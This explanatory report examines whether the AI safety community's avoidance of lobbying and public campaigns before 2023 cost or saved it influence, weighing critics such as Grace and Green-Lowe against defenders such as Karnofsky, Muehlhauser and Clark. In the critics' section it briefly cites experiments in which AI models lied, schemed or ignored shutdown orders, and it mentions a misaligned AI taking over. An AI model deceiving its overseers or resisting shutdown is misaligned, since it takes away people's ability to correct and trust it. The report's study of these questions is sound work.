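# What early restraint on AI policy advocacy cost or saved

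## What the AI safety community did and avoided before 2023

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organizations whose main worry is catastrophic or extinction risk from advanced AI. It grew out of a few small institutes in California and Oxford in the 2000s, and by the early 2020s it had the backing of a large philanthropic foundation and close ties to the leading AI companies. For most of that time its members did research and gave quiet advice. They employed few lobbyists, ran no mass campaign and endorsed almost no bills. In the dispute over this period, "restraint" refers to the community's avoidance of these three activities before about 2023.

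Critics think restraint wasted years in which advocating for particular policies would have been easy. Defenders think it protected the AI safety community's credibility and gave its members time to work out what to ask for.

### From *Superintelligence* to the letters of 2023

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the community and its donors, begins its account in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI first aimed to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2005 it turned to countering AGI's dangers. The field stayed tiny for another decade. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran on about $1 million a year, according to *Potential risks from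 advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2015 overview of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

The main dates after that:

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Oxford institute, publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on how machines far more capable than people might end in human extinction. The Future of Life Institute starts work in Boston under the MIT professor Max Tegmark.
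- 2015: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gives it $10 million to pass on to researchers. OpenAI launches, and Open Philanthropy, later the community's main funder, begins work on AI risk.
- 2016: The White House and a committee of the British Parliament take evidence on AI, some of it from the community.
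- March 2020: The Future of Life Institute endorses a bill in the US Congress.
- 2021: The same institute hires two people to work on European policy.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March to May 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent researchers, leaves Google and warns about the risks. The heads of the leading AI companies sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety.

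### Research, advice, public communication and lobbying

Before 2023, the AI safety community did a great deal of research, a fair amount of advising, some public communication and very little lobbying. Advising means telling officials what experts know, usually because the officials asked, while lobbying means pressing officials for a particular measure. Public communication includes books, journalism and open letters. People who argue about these years often have different activities in mind.

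Most of the money went to research and to training people to do it. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants on AI risk by 2023. Two of the foundation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the field was so young in 2015 that they saw few obvious ways to improve the outcome, so they funded academics, new institutions and training. In Oxford, Bostrom's researchers met staff of the AI company DeepMind every week during 2016. One joint paper described how overseers could repeatedly interrupt certain learning systems without the systems learning from the interruptions.

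The same Oxford group, which had about 24 people, also talked to a surprising number of governments. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists written and oral evidence to a House of Commons committee, evidence to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, a meeting with European Commission officials, and consultations with the British prime minister's office and the US Department of Defense. The Commons committee later recommended a standing commission on AI and cited a submission that the institute had helped write. This is the institute's own account of its influence, and annual reviews tend to leave out failures, but the contacts it lists are hard to reconcile with the idea that these researchers never engaged with governments.

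In 2016 the White House asked for comments on the future of AI and received 161 responses, according to its *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A handful came from the AI safety community, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of them. Bostrom listed four research topics. The Future of Life Institute asked for more research funding. Nate Soares of MIRI suggested incentives for AI developers to cooperate rather than race, and wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space." In MIRI's selection, Stephen Smith of the main scientific association for AI came closest to proposing a restriction. He thought government should consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. His submission also described most AI researchers as skeptical of superintelligence.

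So restraint sometimes meant advising governments not to regulate, rather than just keeping quiet. GiveWell had similarly written the year before that "advocating for regulation would be premature" because people understood the risks and the policy options so poorly.

By 2020 Open Philanthropy was paying for work on governance too. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser, who directed the program, describes grants for research, training, advice to governments, and some advocacy of modest aims, such as better methods for checking that advanced systems are safe. He had no concrete list of policy goals because he was unsure whether tighter regulation would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Recipients included the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and the Wilson Center, which ran seminars on AI for congressional staff. In 2022 the foundation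 in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in a Senate office can shape a bill without anyone registering as a lobbyist, so restraint as defined above still allows a good deal of influence.

The community also voiced its worries in public. Bostrom's book sold widely. Rob Miles began explaining AI risk on YouTube in 2017, and Kelsey Piper began writing about it for Vox in 2018. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind signed the 2015 open letter. But the letter asked for research, which required no sacrifice from signatories, and GiveWell could not tell how many of them meant to endorse the concern about losing control of advanced AI, which was one of many items in the attached research agenda.

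These distinctions matter because people arguing about this since 2023 have often been talking about different things. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, the community's main forum, praised the technical research and granted that the community had made a great effort to reach neighboring experts. It did not argue that public persuasion should have started before the subject was culturally relevant. Its complaint was that nobody had prepared tools and plans for persuading the wider public when the time came. One reply defended the community by pointing to Miles, to Piper and to Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind the US government's AI strategic plan in 2016 and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Perhaps these three could not have spent their time better, but the work of three well-placed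 individuals doesn't amount to a plan, so the complaint still stands.

Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes more broadly the years of work done in private among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. On that view, the advising itself was part of the problem because it took the place of building public support.

Lobbying also takes different resources from advising. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht describes an earlier period when officials wanted a smart expert to explain a new technology without controversy. Once officials have views of their own, Leicht argues, an adviser is pitching one policy against another, which takes allies and political capital. A community that had only ever advised would have had little of either.

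### The main exception

The Future of Life Institute did lobby. Its *FLI February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) advertised a podcast on why people worried about AGI should take part in the AI policy debates of the day. A month later, its *Support for H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) formally endorsed the bill. In it, Tegmark offered the sponsors "our full support" and singled out three provisions. These would have provided federal money for AI safety research, required applicants for some federal grants to submit statements on the ethics of their projects, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. None of these provisions would have bound a company that took no federal money.

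The institute also hired professional lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists three, all former congressional staff, along with bills ranging from the spending act for 2021 to one for 2024. Most of the bills are appropriations bills or versions of a large act on innovation and competition with China.

The Future of Life Institute made tougher requests in Europe. Its two-person team began work in Brussels in May 2021, with the EU's draft AI Act and autonomous weapons as its priorities. Jones's *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (2022) reports that Tegmark told a European Parliament hearing on 21 March that general-purpose AI systems, which the draft seemed likely to exempt, should have to meet the act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That October the institute published a letter in which ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organizations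 EDRi and Access Now, asked for legal duties on the providers of such systems. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) is dated 25 October, five weeks before ChatGPT was released. At least one organization in the community, then, was working with allies to get a specific binding rule before the public was paying attention.

Spending figures give only a rough idea of how big an exception the institute was. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts its total expenses at about $469,000 in 2020 and $16.1 million in 2021. Only the 2021 total was large enough to fund lobbying that an industry would notice, and both totals covered all of the institute's work. In *AMA*, Brakel and Uuk (2022), the two members of the Brussels team, thought their biggest bottleneck was that very few people worked on the same issues. They were recruiting at the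 time, so they had some reason to stress the shortage, though they did name two British research centers that were contributing or starting to. The judgment that there were few lobbyists rests on testimony and scattered records, and putting a number on it would require a proper count of filings.

### An elite-led effort

Campos and Schiff suggest that so little of this resembled a movement because the founders framed AI risk as a set of technical problems for researchers to solve. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people things to do, such as eating less meat, recycling at work, or joining a protest. When the remedy is advanced computer science, members of the public can do almost nothing to help, so organizers have little reason to recruit them.

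An elite-led effort depends on expertise, access and a few rich donors. It can move quickly without mass support, but its survival depends on those donors, as the community found when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in scandal in 2022. A mass movement has voters who call their representatives, and it can threaten a company publicly while negotiating with people inside it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with very little money. He ran hostile advertisements and demonstrations against firms such as Revlon while talking regularly with their employees, until the firms changed their practices. Campos and Schiff add that radical activists can make moderates seem more reasonable to deal with, though they concede that researchers have found radicals can also hurt moderates. The AI safety community had friends and former colleagues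 inside the AI companies, which made talks easier but threats awkward.

This description is persuasive, but it is weaker as evidence that restraint did harm, since Campos and Schiff don't try to show that anyone could have built a mass movement about AGI in, say, 2016. The difficulty is salience, the amount of attention the public and politicians give an issue. Most parents had no reason to think about AI policy until chatbots could write their children's essays. Campos and Schiff suggest that salience stayed low partly because nobody took the concerns to the public. The defender in the LessWrong thread thinks salience was outside the community's control, because for fifteen years voters had cared vastly more about the economy and health care than about AI, with no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did. If that is right, most people would have ignored a campaign in 2016.

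### What the dispute turns on

The arguments rely heavily on two more ideas. One is the policy window, a period in which a problem, a proposed solution and political will coincide, so that change is possible. Muehlhauser tells a story that fits this idea well. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Two American foundations had funded a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and others had written a report for it on controlling the arsenal. The president of one foundation arranged for Carter and the others to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who turned out to be working on a similar scheme. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, drafted with Carter's help, and the resulting program dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

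Both defenders and critics of restraint can cite that story. The experts had done their research before the policy window opened, as defenders would want, but somebody also arranged for them to meet two senators and helped write the law. For AI, Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* dates the opening of the window to 2022. The criticism that the community should have won laws sooner assumes there was an earlier window, unlike the narrower criticism that it was unprepared when the window opened.

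A counterfactual is what would have happened had someone acted differently. In Campos and Schiff's example, Alice receives a grant and makes a discovery. If ten other teams were pursuing the same discovery, one of them would probably have made it anyway, and the grant achieved much less than it seems. The same reasoning applies to restraint. The absence of a law in 2018 doesn't prove that restraint did harm, because advocates might have pushed for one and failed, or won a bad one. Restraint also may not explain the community's good reputation in 2023, since a more outspoken community might have kept it.

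The disputed question is whether the community would have done more to reduce catastrophic risk by taking up advocacy several years earlier than it did. The answer depends on several matters of fact:

- How did journalists and officials treat warnings about advanced AI before 2022, and how much did ChatGPT change that?
- Did people working on the present harms of AI, such as bias and surveillance, fill the policy space that the community left open?
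- What did early campaigning achieve where people tried it, as they did against autonomous weapons?
- Was there a time when industry lobbied so little that rules would have come cheaply?
- Did the quiet years produce ideas, people and institutions that later policy relied on?
- Did the surge of advocacy in 2023 provoke the organized opposition that followed, and would an earlier start have provoked it sooner?
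- How much of this could anyone have known when the choice was made?

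## The case that restraint wasted years

Critics of restraint seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from what they have written since late 2022, it goes roughly like this:

- Influence over a policy is cheapest before its opponents organize.
- Officials' trust, draft laws and skilled advocates all take years to build, so someone has to start long before they matter.
- The people who kept quiet already believed that advanced AI might kill everyone.
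- So every quiet year had a cost.

Hardly anyone disputes that the community believed in the danger, since most of its members had joined for that reason. Three other questions are factual: whether influence was ever easy to gain, whether officials would have listened before ChatGPT, and how long it takes to build trust and skill. This report covers the evidence on the first two later. The critics can speak from experience about the third.

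The argument also depends on early advocates asking for measures that would have helped, an assumption critics tend to leave unstated. Muehlhauser wasn't sure of that in 2020. This kind of doubt, about whether an action would help or harm, is known as sign uncertainty. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, answers this sort of worry by calculating that if a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, while compliance would cost the industry perhaps $1 billion a year. But his calculation assumes that the law would reduce the risk. If a badly designed law raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.1%, the same arithmetic would give a loss of $1 trillion.

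Several of the critics run or ran advocacy groups. Green-Lowe's group was short of money when he wrote his 2025 series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, and the first post was partly a fundraiser. Gabriel Alfour, who made the angriest version of the case in February 2026, devised the main campaign of ControlAI, a group that asks legislators to support binding rules on superintelligence. In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, argued that the bottleneck is now political will rather than research, and declared an interest. Their first-hand experience makes these critics worth listening to, but their estimates of what advocacy can achieve deserve some skepticism. Two other critics have no such stake: Katja Grace, a researcher, and the longtime reader who wrote the 2023 LessWrong post on the community's unpreparedness and had mostly watched the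 AI discussion from a distance.

### An option that few people weighed

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction had dismissed slowing AI without thinking about it. In her caricature of the conversation, some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When somebody then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that coordinating so many people would be delusional. She objected most to the double standard of making enormous efforts to overcome enormous technical obstacles but treating political obstacles as a reason to end the discussion.

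A common reason for dismissing the idea was that rivals would race ahead. Grace tested this with a toy game. Building AI uses one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, so each side should always build. Grace then added a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either or both build, in which case each side loses ten. If your rival builds, you lose six on average by building and ten by holding back, so you build. If your rival holds back, you lose one on average by building and nothing by holding back, so you hold back. The best move is to do whatever the other side does, so it is worth talking to them. Grace admitted that she had made up the numbers, but argued that nobody should assume an arms race without checking.

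She claimed less than people sometimes remember. She could "go either way" on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea, leaned towards yes, and warned that she had seen only her own corner of a large community. She was also writing about slowing AI, not policy advocacy in general, and someone can lobby for whistleblower protection without wanting AI to slow down. The essay is good evidence that a well-placed insider saw little serious discussion of slowing AI, but it doesn't show that trying to do so would have worked.

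Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that computing power and algorithms keep improving during a slowdown, which makes it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. He added that a slowdown would tend to restrict the wrong companies. If public pressure produced limits on "AGI companies", they might bind the firms that have AGI safety teams and miss the ones that say they are only building powerful tools.

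Shah works for a company that such limits would bind, but the objections are serious regardless, though not decisive. Grace's list of options included restricting the production and sale of computing hardware, which would partly address the first objection. A rule based on how much computing power a company uses, rather than on what it calls its product, would cover both kinds of firm. But someone would have had to work out that rule in advance, and the other critics say almost nobody was doing such work.

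### No public message

The 2023 LessWrong post suggested that a decade of preparation might have produced media training, explanations of AI risk for every level of education, answers to common objections and predictable headlines, slogans, and bumper stickers. It argued that twenty years was long enough to train a generation of people and place them in key policy jobs, on the model of the Federalist Society, which did something similar with conservative lawyers in the United States.

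Alfour thinks the silence was a habit, which he calls "the Spectre", rather than an oversight. Whenever someone could have told the public and legislators plainly about the risk of extinction, he argues, the community came up with a more respectable project to do instead, such as testing models or joining an AI company's safety team. In his view, the public and the elites heard about the danger ten years late as a result.

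Leahy and Gabe Alfour had earlier described the reasoning they kept hearing from investors, politicians and members of the community. According to this reasoning, stopping progress towards AGI would be great but isn't feasible, so people should argue for something that is. Openly asking for a halt would damage their credibility, because it lies outside the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. They should therefore be tactical, though without telling outright lies.

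The head of CeSIA describes a recent case in which around ten civil society organizations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them took catastrophic risk seriously in private, but the text named no specific risk because the drafters feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA argued for naming the risks, lost, and sent its own submission.

Earlier advocacy would surely have produced a message, since anyone could write an explainer without permission and a few people already were. One reply to the LessWrong post pointed out that some of the material would have dated quickly, because the arguments that needed answering changed every couple of years. But updating old talking points would have been easier than writing them from scratch.

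It is much less clear who would have listened. Grace thought ordinary people were fairly easy to convince, based on conversations with Uber drivers and a makeup artist, though she had little confidence in this. One reader replied that friends and family treated the same arguments as crazy. Alfour has better evidence. Experts told ControlAI that extinction was too extreme a subject for politicians, but more than a hundred British lawmakers have since backed its campaign. Critics reply that politicians give up very little by signing. The evidence Alfour shares most often is also recent: the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which advocates did not have in 2016. His results therefore count against the advice he was getting in the mid-2020s but provide little evidence about the decade before.

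### No policies ready to propose

Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* argues that good policy ideas don't spread or become law on their own. He complains that nobody turned researchers' ideas into text that a legislature could pass. He sorts governance work by how directly it changes what AI companies do. Governments act directly, advocates press governments, drafters write the bills that advocates promote, commentators improve the drafts, and theorists supply concepts to the commentators. He thinks most AI governance research is commentary or theory, which achieves nothing if any link in this chain is missing.

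He also estimated in May 2025 that a bill with massive support might produce working rules by October 2027, after Congress passed it and an agency hired staff and wrote regulations. Building that support first might take three years, which would move the date to 2030. At the same pace, anyone who wanted rules in force when ChatGPT was released would have had to start campaigning in about mid-2017.

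Some of Green-Lowe's proposals, such as protection for whistleblowers and a requirement for outside audits, depend very little on how AI works. A drafter could have written them in 2017, and a congressional office could have had them on file for years. In December 2024 Green-Lowe met at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

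But the centerpiece of the model bill from Green-Lowe's organization was a licensing system that relied partly on the amount of computation used to train a model, and in 2017 there would have been little basis for choosing a threshold. Green-Lowe replies that imperfect rules are better than none, and his bill would have set up an office to keep revising the thresholds. That is a fair defense of a bill written in 2024, when people at least had large language models to study.

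Grace argues that people who simply want to slow a broad area of activity don't need to wait for a perfect draft, because ignorant regulation does that every day, usually by accident. This only works for people who want slowness for its own sake. Anyone who shares Shah's worry about burdening the more careful companies needs the details to be right, so to them the years of research look less like delay.

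Green-Lowe's own dates suggest a shorter period of waste than "ten years late" does. He accepts that deep uncertainty is proper at the very start of a field, and says it might have been premature for Gregor Mendel to campaign for biodiversity laws. He thinks massive lobbying should have begun "a few years ago". To show that the uncertainty is over, he cites a 2021 mathematical result on why many kinds of AI would tend to seek power, and experiments, most of them later, in which models lied, schemed or ignored orders to shut down. This evidence makes a decent case for starting in 2021 or 2022, but a much weaker one for starting in 2015.

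### No trained advocates

The best-known number in this argument is Green-Lowe's estimate, in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He went through the public websites of the relevant American organizations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, counted government relations and communications staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. This gave the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one.

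He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and people who recruit or train others. He also left out the ten staff of his own organization, because he expected it to close. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. Some researchers also lobby, but when he assumed that each spends a tenth of the week on it and is half as effective as a professional, the ratio was still nearly three to one. He offered the list of names only to people he trusted who had a specific concern, which makes the count hard to check, but the gap is wide enough that a fair number of mistakes wouldn't close it.

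The ratio's meaning is more doubtful. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters but nearly useless to two. The comparison works if research matters only through the advocates working at the time. But a 2018 paper could still help an advocate in 2023, so a field might sensibly do its research first and hire lobbyists later. The count also dates from 2025, two years after advocacy took off. The earlier ratio was probably more lopsided, but Green-Lowe didn't measure it.

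His stronger argument is that people get better at politics by doing it. They learn which version of a pitch works by watching how people react, and they build relationships that white papers can't replace. He recommends starting on less controversial bills, or in state and local politics, where mistakes do less damage. A few people could have done that in 2017 without attracting much attention, and by 2023 they would have had six years of practice.

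Green-Lowe doubts there was a period when influence was easy to gain, and this argument doesn't depend on one. He thinks opposition appears whenever somebody introduces a serious bill, and that nothing important could have passed without the big technology companies' lobbyists noticing. Part of his worry about delay is that the companies will keep growing until the government can no longer control them.

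When a 2022 post argued that more people should leave technical research and try to buy time, the prevailing answer was that the community's outreach would be clumsy and would therefore backfire. So people avoided advocacy because they were bad at it, which kept them from improving. The head of CeSIA, who now wants far more advocacy, still thinks that answer was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time.

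The Center for AI Policy shows how hard it was to catch up. It took a year to assemble a team of ten. Over two years, the staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, ran eight briefings and got edits accepted in three draft bills. The Center ran out of money and closed in 2025. A former employee who wrote some of its reports blames funders for setting the bar for advocacy too high, and guesses that less than 3% of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy. The same person reports that people who knew the funders put more of the blame on the Center, which had hired too fast and lost two founding members to disagreements over direction.

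Funders had reason to be cautious, because a failed research project usually just wastes money, whereas bad advocacy can lock in a flawed law or turn an issue partisan. The Center also couldn't show them much evidence that its work had mattered. When asked, the former employee says that "we don't really know". If a full-time team in Washington couldn't tell in 2025, with AI in the news every day, it is hard to be confident about what a similar team would have achieved in 2017. Still, some of the earlier team's staff would have been experienced by the time that experience was needed.

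### No allies

The head of CeSIA compares AI safety with climate change. By 2025 the UN's climate body had admitted 3,907 organizations as observers, while AI safety had about 45 organizations doing non-technical work, with roughly 500 people between them. The comparison is loose, since the climate figure includes industry groups and the environmental movement is more than fifty years old. But the number of organizations matters because officials seldom change their minds after one conversation. In one study, ten minutes of careful doorstep persuasion moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. On this account, half an hour with a minister's chief of staff will do almost nothing unless the same message keeps arriving from people who don't work together.

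That supports the claim that coalitions take years to build. It also counts against the idea that a handful of people alone could have persuaded governments to act in 2016.

Events may persuade faster than allies do. The head of CeSIA partly concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew attention in 2026 for its hacking ability, did more to make politicians aware of cyber risk than all civil society groups combined. But most of the officials CeSIA met worried about hacking and not about losing control of AI, and some asked whether the whole thing was hype. According to the post, a shock only changes policy when people have already learned what it would mean. This is plausible and is the best argument for having started early, though one disappointing case can't establish it.

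Before 2023, the community had allies inside the AI companies and was afraid of losing them. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She answered that many of those researchers were worried too, citing a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. She also asked why the AI safety community had to do the campaigning, when plenty of people outside it had just as much at stake.

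Early advocates could have looked for those people, as the Future of Life Institute did in Brussels in 2022, but partners bring their own causes. One reader, looking back at Grace's essay after many people had taken up her suggestion, thought it was among the most important posts of 2022 but was uneasy about what had followed. Most of the arguments catching on were about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation. The reader thought these arguments, taken seriously, would count against much ordinary technological progress, and found it hard to stay in an alliance without starting to repeat its beliefs.

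## The case that restraint paid off, or ended too soon

Most defenders of restraint claim only that the AI safety community was right to stay out of politics before ChatGPT. Anton Leicht also thinks it should have held off on pushing for binding rules for some time afterwards. Someone can accept the first claim without the second, and the reasons people gave for restraint at the time apply mainly to the first.

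### Publicity and premature rules

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, explained why the foundation was making AI risk a priority. He thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. He believed that efforts to publicize the risks had already contributed to crude and inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. The prospect of regulation could then make AI researchers hostile to any discussion of the risks, and he wanted those researchers to lead the work on them.

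He expected regulation at that point to be unhelpful because the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good. Rules would slow down useful products and might drive research underground or abroad. He even hesitated to pay people to study the misuse of AI, since they would have an incentive to draw as much attention as possible to their subject.

But Karnofsky was interested in funding institutions that would publicly analyze whether and when governments should step in, even if their answer for the foreseeable future was "don't". He thought the risks had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was "already a live risk". That attention is also the best reply to his worry about publicity. If other people were already producing bad coverage, silence from the more careful experts wasn't going to improve it.

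His own inquiries suggest that the fear of hostile researchers was somewhat exaggerated. He asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and 25 agreed. He met fewer strong skeptics than he expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. But a few prominent people he suspected of skepticism declined to talk. The conversations were also about a foundation's plans rather than a bill, and researchers who welcome grants may still oppose a licensing law.

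### Not knowing whether a law would help

By 2020 Open Philanthropy's main reason for caution was uncertainty about whether its efforts would help or harm. Muehlhauser worried that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might favor countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He was just as unsure about speeding AI up, which might make politics less zero-sum through faster economic growth but would leave less time to prepare.

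He illustrated the cost of this kind of doubt with two imaginary grants of $1 million each:

| | No effect | +100 units of benefit | −100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that can only fail | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Grant that can also do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |

The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it is worth only half as much as the first. A funder who backs long shots can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage. Muehlhauser ran into this problem more often in governance than in technical research, which helps explain where the money went. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, which offered career advice in the same period, told newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works and doing research "rather than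 pushing for a specific proposal", on the grounds that people can easily make things worse by accident.

But sign uncertainty applies to inaction too. The units in the table compare making a grant with not making it, so the second row also describes the choice to hold back. Holding back has a 20% chance of avoiding a great harm and a 40% chance of forgoing a great good, for an average loss of 20 units. Such doubt is a reason to look for a better use of the money, but it is a reason to do nothing only if the expected harm is at least as large as the expected good. Muehlhauser gave no probabilities for any real law, so nobody can say which case applied. He did say that the doubt often pushed a goal below the foundation's bar for funding, which amounts to saying that the money had better uses. But in 2016 Karnofsky had described the foundation as shorter of staff capacity than of money, so grants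 may have been competing mainly for staff time.

Most of the money went to technical research as the better use, but whether that research helped or did harm also turned out to be uncertain. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that people who hoped to make AI safe did much of the work that made it more capable. Several of them developed a way to train language models on human feedback. Others joined a project called WebGPT, partly because they thought a model that could look things up online would be more honest. One of the researchers later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into the field.

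Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and Paul Christiano, who worked on the feedback method, thinks the method mattered little to ChatGPT's success. Still, this history makes it hard to treat research as the safe choice and lobbying as the risky one. Defenders of restraint can use the same history. One commenter did so in a reply to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, writing that founding OpenAI was one of the plans people actually carried out to deal with AI risk, and that it sped AI up.

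Defenders can also say that laws are harder to undo than grants. Jack Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, calls policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give power back. Clark has an interest in the matter, since he co-founded Anthropic, which a licensing law would bind. His point is still a good one, but delay can also be irreversible if, as Green-Lowe fears, the companies outgrow the government.

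### False alarms

The credibility argument for restraint is that when a warning doesn't come true, people discount the next one. The best-documented case comes from Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 when it announced its language model GPT-2. The company at first released only part of the system and warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam. Critics saw this as strange marketing, an insult to academic openness, or the work of young people who didn't understand the world.

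Five years later Clark checked the predictions. They had all come true, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and the effects so far seemed less serious than he had feared. The most disruptive use had been people churning out low-grade text for money, which OpenAI hadn't predicted. Clark also suspects that the partial release backfired, because other groups built and published comparable models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. He concluded that people who understand a technology can foresee what will go wrong but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely, which matters a great deal if they want a law now.

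Leicht gives a more recent example in the 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press. Advocates often talked about AI helping someone make a dangerous pathogen, because it made the risk vivid. They hedged carefully in writing, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and some decision-makers came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When new evidence suggested that current biological risks were limited, the advocates lost credibility. Leicht doesn't name the decision-makers, so it is hard to judge how much credibility the advocates lost, or for how long.

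Clark's career suggests that a false alarm needn't do much harm. After the GPT-2 episode, he testified before Congress and took part in the international AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Some early requests also don't depend on getting the timing right. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI also urged governments to monitor AI's effects on society and measure its progress, and in 2024 Clark still thought this was right.

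An early warning can also give forecasters credibility if it comes true. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader recalls thinking that AI was "a nothingburger" and that a forecast of AGI by 2047 was ludicrous. Rapid progress since then convinced this reader that the AI safety community had been right, and if anything too cautious, about where AI was heading. This is one person on a friendly forum, but forecasters can only get this sort of credit for predictions they made in public. That is a stronger reason to have spoken up early than to have lobbied for laws, which might have failed even though the forecast was correct. Clark (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Import AI 405*. He wanted to be more forthright about his belief that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he was wary of backing policies that only made sense if he was right.

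### Too little to ask for

The maturity argument is that nobody in 2016 had much to ask governments for. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that nobody had a good plan for AI risk, and that people can't communicate a plan that doesn't exist. Others recalled that much of the community had once expected a brilliant person or a small group to build AGI more or less in a basement, because they thought insight mattered more than resources. Laws about big companies would have done little in that scenario.

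One way to test this is to ask whether later proposals could have been drafted in 2016. Several could have been, including Green-Lowe's whistleblower and audit rules. A law funding a government agency to track what AI can do would have been just as easy to write.

Rules triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model are the hard case. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Such thresholds make sense only if more computation tends to produce more capable and more dangerous models. According to Ngo, even specialists were slow to believe this. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for it around 2018 in a long document he never released. In 2019 Jan Leike gave DeepMind's safety team a talk that used similar reasoning to suggest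 very short timelines of about six years. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at the company sympathized except Shane Legg, one of its founders. OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which measured how language models improve with more computation, did a lot to alert academics to this in 2020.

So a drafter in 2016 could have written the clause but would have had little reason to choose computation as the trigger, though a well-informed drafter had a reason by 2020.

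An early threshold might not have lasted, either. Clark estimates, generously, that GPT-2 cost $100,000 to train in 2019 and that a comparable model cost $500 in 2024, a 200-fold drop. Cheaper computing and better algorithms both contributed. A threshold low enough to cover GPT-2 would soon have applied to hobbyists, while equally capable models fell below it. Clark takes this as proof that nobody can control such a technology. It does seem to rule out keeping any particular level of capability scarce for long, but officials can still target whichever models are newest and most expensive by raising the threshold as costs fall.

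The maturity argument is therefore right about computation thresholds until roughly 2019 and wrong about much else. This supports the critics less than it seems to, because the measures someone could have drafted in 2016 were mostly mild. A monitoring office might have been very useful by 2023, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from training a dangerous model.

### Credit for the groundwork

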